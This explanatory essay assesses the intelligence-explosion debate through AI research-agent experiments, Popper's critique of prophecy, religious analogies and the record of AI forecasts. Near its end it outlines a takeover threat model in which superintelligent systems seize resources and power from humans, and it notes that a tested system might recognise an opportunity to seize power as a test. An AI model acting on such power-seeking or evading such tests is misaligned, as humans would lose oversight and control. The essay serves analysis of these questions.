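The agents did better than expected at engineering. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost everything that broke. They also started with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human authors had tried first.

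The agents were much worse at deciding what the evidence showed and when to change course. The agent working on personality planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tested a few possible alarms based on the model's internal workings and, when these failed, concluded that no such alarm could work. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning their experiments. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

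Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software for running agents. The agent had many of the same problems but managed its money differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the researchers were also known for doubting that an intelligence explosion is near, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results. But bias alone is unlikely to explain the low grades. Both papers broke NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review, and the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human ones.

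A bigger limitation is that the models are no longer the best available. Later evidence suggests the same conclusion but is less detailed. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on open scientific problems, reports that in early trials agents often stopped before they had a complete submission. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes another test by Epoch AI, whose early results indicate that AI cannot yet do so.

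Salvaggio takes the NeurIPS experiment as evidence that models cannot redirect their own work. It does support this for the models involved, but it is weaker evidence against Patel, who claims that AI can improve models by pursuing measurable goals, not that it has to write good conference papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already outperformed human experts at some tasks with measurable goals, such as making the training of small language models more efficient.

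The experiment also suggests how AI might learn to do open-ended research. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. Researchers would have to test the reviewers on both good and bad papers to find out whether they can tell the difference.

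### Results that would settle the dispute

The clearest test of whether skills transfer would compare two copies of the same model, after developers had trained one of them further on mathematics and code with checkable answers. Both would attempt tasks that this training did not include, such as choosing research questions, persuading people or learning an unfamiliar game. If the copy with extra training did much better on those tasks, its skills would have transferred. Public benchmarks can't show this, because outsiders don't know what else the developers trained a model to do.

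Repeating the NeurIPS experiment with each new generation of models would provide weaker but more practical evidence. Skills would appear to be spreading if human authors began to accept the agents' papers even though developers had not trained the models on similar research. If authors kept rejecting the papers for the same reasons over several generations while scores in coding and mathematics rose, that would be good evidence that skills were not spreading. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Repeating those ratings could show whether automation was reaching the tasks that depend most on judgement.

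Patel's argument needs a different test, because he expects general ability to come from better methods of learning rather than directly from skill at research. AI would have to do most of the work of developing a new learning method, choosing it by its results on measures like the ones he lists. The resulting model would have to be much better at tasks that nobody had used to choose the method or train the model.

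The researcher Ege Erdil has made two predictions that could serve this purpose. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. But he gives only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than every human expert before 2029, while his opponent in the debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it above 50%.

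A model that could beat games unlike any it had trained on would be strong evidence for Patel's view, especially if it learned them about as quickly as a person does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test with a complex board game in which models seemed to have trouble learning from experience. Kirgis and colleagues report that leading models did not improve at this game even after 30 attempts, although they could keep notes on what they had learned. If automated research makes models cheaper to train and better at predicting text, but they still learn new games no faster than before, then better research will not have produced a more general mind, as Patel's route to general ability requires.

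## Prediction and prophecy

Measurements can settle the dispute over an intelligence explosion only if the people who expect one would let the results change their minds. Some critics doubt that they would, and regard the singularity as a prophecy or as a religious belief in scientific language. The charge of prophecy draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who made it in the mid-20th century against Marxists and others who believed they had discovered the laws of history.

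### Eclipses and revolutions

Popper distinguished *conditional predictions*, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen", from *prophecies*, which have the form "Y will happen". "If a city doubles its bus fares, fewer people will take the bus" is a conditional prediction, which anyone can check in cities that raise their fares. "Capitalism will collapse" is a prophecy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought that natural scientists mostly make conditional predictions, and that prophets of history had mistaken a rare exception, forecasting eclipses, for the normal case.

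Astronomers can announce an eclipse unconditionally because they can calculate from the laws of motion where the Earth and Moon will be in fifty years if they are in certain positions today, and they can observe that the two are in those positions. Popper argued that this works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. The solar system has all three properties, partly because vast empty distances separate it from other stars, while human society has none of them.

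He also accused prophets of history of mistaking trends for laws. A trend is a fact about one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it, while a law holds wherever its conditions are met. The blog Farnam Street quotes his complaint that such thinkers treat trends as unconditional. He thought technical progress was one of the trends that had misled them.

Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the 1957 version of Popper's best-known argument, which concerns the growth of knowledge. That growth strongly influences history, and nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the course of history. Predicting a discovery in full would require already having the knowledge, so anyone who could have explained in 1957 how the internet would work would have had that knowledge in 1957. In *Apocalyptomania*,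 Howard recalls a report on future technology that President Roosevelt commissioned in 1937. The report did not anticipate nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics or computers, although the science behind nearly all the technologies it missed already existed.

Popper thought his argument ruled out social prediction only to the extent that new knowledge could change the outcome. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

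### The singularity in both forms

In Popper's terms, Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years is a prophecy, and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a trend. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone objects to futurists presenting such forecasts as science, but not to their making them.

Good's argument was conditional, because he described what would follow if people built an ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky and Soares put their condition in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want people not to build such a machine, so they cannot think the outcome is inevitable.

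In principle, someone could forecast an intelligence explosion the way astronomers forecast an eclipse. In the economists' model, progress keeps accelerating if AI does all the research on AI software, the returns to research (r) stay above 1, and nothing else runs short. But a forecaster would need evidence that these conditions hold, and nobody has it, since estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

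AI research is also far from isolated. In *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers of Artificial*, Ben-Ari (2017) finds it disconcerting that believers in the singularity ignore outside factors such as wars, famines and global warming. A war could cut off the supply of chips, and a government could shut down a laboratory. But the faster an intelligence explosion was, the less time there would be for such events to interrupt it. Popper's objection is therefore stronger against forecasts of when an explosion will start than of how it would proceed.

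Popper's argument about knowledge seems to rule out the singularity, since an intelligence explosion would consist of new discoveries. Horner, in *Googling the Future*, likewise argues that better techniques and evidence would not solve all the problems of forecasting, and that the only rational response to futurism is profound scepticism. But it is sometimes possible to predict how fast knowledge will grow without knowing what people will discover. For decades, chip makers used Moore's law to predict roughly how many transistors would fit on a chip, without knowing how they would make them fit. Popper could answer that Moore's law was only a trend and might have ended in any year. Such forecasts can be useful, but they depend on conditions that may change.

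The argument about knowledge also counts against confident reassurance. If nobody can predict discoveries, nobody can know that AI research will stall or that people will learn to control superintelligence in time. MIRI partly avoids this problem by predicting extinction only if developers build superintelligence with something like today's understanding and methods, so a breakthrough in controlling AI would prevent the disaster without proving MIRI wrong.

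### Whether anything would count against it

Critics complain that nothing would make believers give up the singularity. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that vague terms such as "superintelligence" and "singularity" leave room for unfounded claims. Without a definition of superintelligence, nobody can show that it has failed to arrive. Perone quotes Popper's remark that prophets run little risk of exposure, because they can always retreat to less sweeping predictions.

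Chalmers's prediction seems vulnerable to this complaint, but it could be shown to be wrong. He concludes that superintelligence will arrive "before too long, absent defeaters", where "before too long" means within centuries and a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. If superintelligence never arrived, he could blame a defeater only if the systems had that ability. If AI systems had all the resources they needed, worked hard at improving themselves, and still made smaller and smaller gains, they would lack the ability, and Chalmers would be wrong.

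Critics cannot consistently say both that the singularity hypothesis is untestable and that the evidence is against it. Thorstad takes the second position, and his objection to the hypothesis's growth assumptions makes sense only if evidence can count for or against them.

Even in physics, a failed prediction rarely refutes a theory at once. In the 19th century, two astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by calculating where an unknown planet would have to be, and a third then found Neptune there. Popper considered this a triumph for Newton's physics. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that if the third astronomer had seen nothing, scientists would have blamed the atmosphere, or asteroids blocking the view, and kept the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Popper came to accept such revisions if scientists had some reason for them other than avoiding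 refutation.

The same rule can distinguish a fair defence of the singularity from an evasion. Suppose AI takes over the research at a laboratory and progress slows. A defender might say the laboratory had too few computers. That is fair if she predicts that a laboratory with more computers will do better and accepts the result. If she has a new excuse for every failure, she is no longer making a prediction.

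Forecasters can also keep moving the date. Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, and *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares AI warnings with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. But moving the date is not always evasive. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance each year that an intelligence explosion will begin. She will always give even odds that it begins within about the next 14 years, so her date gets a year later every year even though her estimate of the yearly chance stays the same.

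Her forecast can still lose credibility. If she is right, the chance of thirty years passing without an explosion is about 21%. If the yearly chance is really 1%, it is about 74%. Someone who initially thought her yearly figure and 1% equally likely should, after thirty years without an explosion, favour 1% by more than three to one. Those years are weaker evidence against her forecast if the chance rises as AI improves, because an explosion would then have been unlikely early on. Forecasters also sometimes move their dates earlier, as Patel did in 2026, which people who are only postponing a failed prophecy have no need to do.

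### Extrapolating through a break

If the singularity is a break in history, the trends before it are a poor guide to what comes after, yet people often extend those trends to show that it is coming. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Nordmann calls this simple-minded extrapolation, and he doubts that technology in general has been speeding up at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less progress, apart from computers and reproductive medicine. His list has the same weakness as Kurzweil's charts of milestones, since someone else could choose different inventions.

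Nordmann's example of reading a brain's signals with a computer is more convincing. In 2002, patients could send 2 bits of information a minute this way, and in 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Participants at a workshop suggested that if progress continued at a similar rate, the method might be as fast as speech by 2020. But two measurements cannot show how the speed will grow. If it rose by the same amount every year, patients would reach about 22 letters a minute in 2020, but if it rose by the same percentage, they would reach about 179,000, more than 200 times as fast as people talk. He adds that the forecast ignored what limited the method, the intense concentration needed to send each bit.

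Following a trend up to a break can be reasonable. A cook can estimate when a pan of water will boil from how its temperature is rising, even though the temperature will stop rising at that point, and she can use her knowledge of boiling to predict what happens after that. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can similarly use current trends to estimate when AI will take over AI research, and a theory of self-improvement to predict what happens next. Unlike the cook, however, they have no past cases to draw on, because nobody has seen AI take over its own development.

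Climate scientists and epidemiologists also make projections about conditions nobody has yet seen, which they can do because they test parts of their models separately. Laboratory experiments show how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and early cases of a new disease show roughly how many people each patient infects. If that number is above 1, the disease spreads, much as growth in the economists' model accelerates if r is above 1. With three new infections per patient and no change in behaviour, a standard model implies that about 94% of people will eventually catch the disease. If people stay at home and far fewer catch it, the prediction was not wrong, because it assumed that behaviour would not change.

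Epidemic models show that a projection into unfamiliar conditions need not be a prophecy. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are still much less secure, because there has never been one to check them against, while epidemiologists can check their models against the many epidemics they have followed from beginning to end.

### The horizon paradox

Vinge wrote that our models would no longer apply after the singularity, but he also predicted that the human era would end. If no model applies, it is hard to see how he could know that. Anyone who says that nothing beyond the singularity can be foreseen, but still predicts extinction, has the same problem.

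Even the comparison with a black hole's event horizon allows for some prediction. Physicists can predict that an astronaut who crosses the horizon will never come back, although they could not see what happened to her inside.

Defenders of the risk argument prefer the comparison with chess, which shows that a person can know that something will happen without knowing how. An amateur can predict that she will lose to a grandmaster even though she cannot predict the grandmaster's moves.

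This answers the charge of contradiction, but it does not show that extinction is likely. Besides knowing that her opponent is better, the amateur knows that the grandmaster wants to win, that only one of them can, and that they start with equal pieces. If her opponent were a teacher who sometimes let pupils win, she could not infer the result from the difference in skill. She might also win if the grandmaster started with only a king and two pawns.

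A forecast of extinction needs premises about what a superintelligence would want and what resources it would have. The strong form of the event horizon claim, that superhuman minds are completely unpredictable, rules out such premises and leaves no more reason to expect extinction than paradise. The risk argument therefore has to reject that claim.

### From "if" to "then"

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how some warnings begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now, as if the technology were certain. For example, if scientists could stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. That conditional is reasonable, but it can turn into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

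Nordmann was writing mostly about technologies for enhancing people, but he finds a similar mistake in Bostrom's work on AI. Bostrom argued that anyone who imagines the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that might be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses him of treating two possibilities as equally probable just because neither is certain. But Bostrom's conclusion doesn't require them to be equally probable, because a possibility can be worth considering even if its probability is well below one half.

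The mistake Nordmann describes is easy to make in a long argument. If an argument has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has only about a 33% chance, even though each step is likely. It helps to consider the steps separately. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* divides Vinge's argument into three claims: people will build computers of at least human intelligence, those computers will rapidly make themselves far more intelligent, and the world will become unrecognisable as a result. A reader can accept the first claim and doubt the second.

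Howard worries that if people treat extinction as infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it will dominate every decision. By that reasoning, they should reject every innovation, because each might have an unimagined catastrophic effect. This is a good objection to using infinite losses, but with finite losses the size of the probability matters. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, while a one-in-a-trillion chance is an expected loss of less than a hundredth of one life. Most people who argue for existential risk from AI claim that the probability is substantial, so their critics have to dispute that claim.

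Nordmann offers global warming as a better model. There, people first studied the present conditions on which the "if" depended, examining whether the trend was real and likely to continue. The AI debate has since moved closer to this standard. METR's assessment and the estimates of r have faults, but they concern work already under way. Howard reassured his readers that nobody was trying to build general AI, but companies now pursue it openly. OpenAI's stated mission, which Thelot quotes, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

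### Belief without evidence

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue that people who expect the singularity are relying on faith. They discuss beliefs about things that are "weighty and unseen", such as the belief that the singularity will arrive within about a century. A rationalist requires a proof or at least a very clear argument for such a belief, and an empiricist requires direct perception. A *fideist* holds that one should believe even without evidence, or against it. Since the Bringsjords reject the arguments for the singularity and nobody has perceived it, they conclude that believers must be fideists.

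Their three categories leave out most of the reasons people have for beliefs about the future. Engineers cannot prove that a new bridge will stand for fifty years, or observe it in advance, but they can expect it to without relying on faith because they have tested the materials and studied similar bridges. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance after looking at estimates of r is also reasoning from evidence, though the evidence is much weaker. The charge of fideism fits only people who are certain of the singularity and would stay certain whatever happened.

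The Bringsjords also cited as evidence against the singularity that a bright toddler was far better at conversation than any computer. That was a reasonable point in 2011, but language models can now discuss almost any subject at length. If computers' inability to converse was evidence against the singularity, this progress should be at least weak evidence for it.

### The religious comparison

Other critics compare belief in the singularity to religion. In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (The Myth of the Singularity), the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (2017) discusses the fear that machines will push humanity aside and the hope that people will become immortal by copying their minds onto computers. According to Ben-Ari, Ganascia draws a parallel with monotheistic religions and their faith in a better world.

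Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a similar comparison in detail and called the belief "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson summarise his argument that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec took the structure of their popular books from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. Beliefs can still differ greatly despite a shared structure. Geraci and Robinson also mention Noreen Herzfeld, who found that such promises conflict with most Christian ideas of transcendence.

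Thelot extends the comparison to people who fear AI. In many apocalyptic stories, a prophet warns a corrupt world, a period of suffering called the *tribulation* follows, humanity is nearly destroyed, and a saviour brings about a perfect age. In Thelot's AI version, mass unemployment is the tribulation, a deceptive superintelligence is the Antichrist, and a few technologists are the saviours. The last judgement depends on who can afford the technology that saves people. Thelot infers from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties.

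Some of the parallels depend on combining the beliefs of different people. Kurzweil promises a better world but does not expect humanity to be destroyed first, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect destruction with no paradise afterwards and want governments to prevent it. Neither view fits Thelot's religious pattern, in which the catastrophe is necessary for salvation. The comparison with the Antichrist is also loose because, as Eden points out, careful writers on AI risk fear an AI that is indifferent to people rather than evil.

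Even a perfect resemblance to prophecy would not show that the warnings were false. Thelot's secular example of the pattern is an approaching asteroid that scientists work out how to divert at the last second. Astronomers who warned of a real asteroid would fit the pattern as well as a false prophet would, and measuring the asteroid's orbit would show who was right. The long record of failed doomsday predictions is a reason for caution, but it is biased because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

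The singularity's resemblance to religious prophecy can help explain why people believe in it. People may accept a familiar and satisfying story on weak evidence, so anyone drawn to the singularity for that reason should check the arguments with extra care. The same applies to anyone who rejects it because it sounds religious.

Comparing a new belief with an older one can also show that they share problems. In *Software Immortals*, Proudfoot (2012) compares the hope of living on as software with belief in resurrection, and asks whether the software version works any better. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, so a computer that ran the same pattern would be that person. Proudfoot replies that a computer could run two copies after someone's death. If each copy is the dead person, the copies must also be the same person as each other, even if one lives online and the other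 in a robot on a distant planet. This is a serious objection to digital immortality, but it doesn't address whether AI could improve itself or kill people.

### A version that could fail

These replies help only those who are willing to say what would prove them wrong. The singularity argument for existential risk could take the form of four conditional predictions:

1. If AI does nearly all the research on AI software, with no additional people or computers, each doubling of the software's efficiency will take less time than the last, for at least ten doublings.
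2. The resulting systems will outperform the best human experts even at tasks for which they had no specific training, including persuasion and strategy.
3. If such systems try to gain money, computers and influence, they will succeed even when people with weaker AI try to stop them.
4. If developers still use something like today's training methods, some of these systems will try to take power from people, and humanity will permanently lose control.

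Each prediction could fail separately.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Accelerating progress | Several doublings in a row each take longer than the last, or progress speeds up only when developers add computers |
| General ability | Systems keep improving at AI research but not at unfamiliar tasks |
| Power over people | In realistic contests, more capable systems do no better against human defenders than weaker ones |
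| Loss of control | Systems leave real chances to gain power unused, and researchers can confirm from their internal workings that they are not waiting for a better one |

The first prediction might be quick to test. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and, as in the earlier examples, β (the rate at which ideas become harder to find) is 1. If r is 1.3, the third doubling takes about 8 months, and if r is 0.7, it takes about 18 months. Researchers could probably measure that difference. But if r is 1.05 or 0.95, the third doubling takes about 11 or 13 months, and ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. Even if growth accelerated over three doublings, that would not show that it would keep accelerating over ten.

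The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to measure efficiency and how much human help to allow. They would also need a deadline, so that nobody could keep saying AI had not yet taken over enough of the research. A full-scale test might start the intelligence explosion it was meant to detect, so it would be safer to begin with AI agents that repeatedly improve small models on a fixed set of computers. If the gains shrank, defenders could argue that large models would behave differently, but they would have to predict at what size the gains would stop shrinking.

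The fourth prediction is the hardest to test. Researchers can give a system an apparent opportunity to seize power and see whether it does. They learn something important if it does, but a system that doesn't may either not want power or have recognised the test.

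## How past forecasts have fared

Nobody has run those four tests yet, but people have been making dated forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates have passed. The fair way to compare believers with sceptics is to check what each side expected, by when, and what happened.

### Early forecasts and expert surveys

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, made forecasts that were far too optimistic, as Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* recounts. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil also gave dates.

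| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will beat the world chess champion by 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine will more likely than not exist by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do by 1985 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1970 | Human-level AI will arrive by 1978 at the latest | Did not happen |
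| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence will exist by 2023 | No such intelligence by 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045 | Still open |

Vinge predicted only that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023, so on a generous reading he could still be right if the methods of that year turn out to be enough. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

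Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 seems much less extravagant now than in about 2014, when Popular Science called the singularity "the rapture for nerds". The same article quoted Ramez Naam, already a sceptic, as saying that AI was not heading towards general ability and that engineers were only building better specialised systems. That soon proved a poor forecast, because language models can do a wide range of tasks.

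Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. Experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of amateurs, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. This is good evidence that, before 2012, expertise did not help people predict when human-level AI would arrive. It is weak evidence about whether experts do better now that they have years of measured progress to work from.

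The answers AI researchers give in surveys also depend on how the questions are worded. In a large 2023 survey, some researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it makes little sense for the second date to come 69 years after the first. Both dates had also changed considerably in a year, from 2060 and 2164 in answer to the same questions. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

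The survey's lead author complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because they misunderstand them. But even a perfect sample of researchers would give unreliable dates if the researchers had no settled view.

### What sceptics expected

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their short-term forecasts with what happened. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

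Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on these three tests and the Olympiad an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. A single mistake about the speed of AI progress would explain all four underestimates, so they are not independent failures. The forecasters were not sceptical about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did.

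AI researchers made an even larger mistake about mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one in 2026, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, solved another by proving the Riemann hypothesis. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

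In March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, Marcus published the article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He suggested that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might already be approaching diminishing returns. In November 2024 he wrote that language models had reached diminishing returns. According to Todd, AI began to improve faster in 2024 and has kept to the faster trend since. Marcus also warned that these systems would be unreliable, and he was closer to right about that, since the best models still occasionally fail easy questions.

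Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. In a survey about 2025, participants predicted that the best model would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. Overall, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the participants' predictions for that year were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue.

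The AI companies' leaders, by contrast, have predicted progress slightly too early. Todd thinks that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked well. The deadline for a larger prediction is now close. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance. AI has since solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians, but nobody has shown that it can do the same in most other fields.

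### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo has the best record among those who expect an intelligence explosion. In August 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. He described the most plausible course for one year, treated it as having happened, and then did the same for the next.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the results with the forecaster. He had foreseen that chatbots would earn back their training costs in 2023, that models would improve by writing notes to themselves before answering, and that developers would connect several models into teams that check one another's work. He had also foreseen that AI assistants would become useful in 2026, without any visible effect on economic growth by then. He was wrong about chip factories, which took longer to build than he thought,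 and about propaganda, where he expected AI to help split the internet into separate systems for different political camps. He also thought developers would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in coding, mathematics and web research.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were correct, nine were partly correct and seven were wrong. Two of the 19 predictions for 2022 and 2023 were wrong, compared with five of the 16 for 2024, so he seems to have been less accurate about years further ahead.

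That is impressive for a story written before ChatGPT, though the grades are one reader's judgement. People remember this scenario partly because it proved accurate, and nobody has counted the scenarios from 2021 that did not. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

### Whether AI 2027 is early or late

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to the years ahead. In its scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and humanity loses control, and another in which they slow down.

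*AI 2027* used its authors' *modal* year for superintelligence, meaning the single most likely one. Their medians were later, but many readers took 2027 as the date by which the authors thought superintelligence more likely than not. To see the difference, suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her cumulative probability only passes 50% in 2029. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he thought slower progress considerably more likely.

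The authors have changed their dates several times. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had argued for later dates from the start, found that their forecasts drifted towards its own during 2025 and then moved back. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. In April, he moved it to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, a group that includes Kokotajlo forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers, a harder milestone, will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

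In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that by the end of 2025 measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own AI 2027 scenario. For instance, they had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

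The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure came mostly from measures such as test scores and the building of data centres. The authors themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of research, on which an intelligence explosion depends, was only 17% of what they had predicted. One reply was that revenue, which does reflect real-world usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. Todd put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $65 billion in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

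By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. It also recorded a clear failure. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a national priority, and neither seems to have happened.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate from it that AI alone makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz also said progress was several months ahead.

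Naam thinks reality is far behind the scenario. The tasks that AI can complete in the scenario are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times as long as those in Google's.

The two sides are measuring different things at different companies. AI could be speeding up Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks while OpenAI's models still fail at long, untidy ones. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, and complains that the company has not published comparable data. The gap he found may also be partly due to a mistake in the scenario, whose team admits that its original graph of task lengths rose faster than its model implied. By early 2026, task lengths on METR's tests had kept up with the corrected curve.

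The claim to be five months ahead of schedule depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of how much AI speeds up research. At the low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold acceleration, AI would add only about a quarter to the pace of progress, and the lead would shrink or vanish. Within a year, the forecasters' own estimate went from being the furthest behind schedule of all their measures to being ahead of it. Some of that change is real, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody can measure the speedup well yet.

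### From capability to takeoff and extinction

People who expected rapid progress have recently predicted AI's capabilities better than their critics have. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, concedes this, although he doubts that an intelligence explosion is near. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. This record is much less informative about how fast a takeoff would be or whether it would kill anyone.

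Forecasts of capability mostly extend measurable trends. Kokotajlo forecast the move from text predictors to agents by asking what researchers would obviously try next. A forecast of takeoff concerns what happens after AI replaces those researchers, which has never happened, so there is no trend to extend. A curve can fit for decades and then fail when the process behind it changes, as von Foerster's did. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers more technological transitions than his earlier story, including the intelligence explosion, and should be harder to get right. When she asked how much she should trust him given his record, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

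His group's forecasts have already underestimated acceleration once. Less than three months before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 at under 4%. That error doesn't support the sceptics, but it shows that the model described the feedback loop badly. Until August, the model had also left out the time it takes to train a new system after each improvement in methods. Adding it made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

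People can also agree about test scores but disagree about what will follow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone who expects high scores may still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because she thinks tests are a poor guide to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the date when AI gains some ability, the date when people can no longer change the outcome, and the date when everyone is dead. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will lose control that year.

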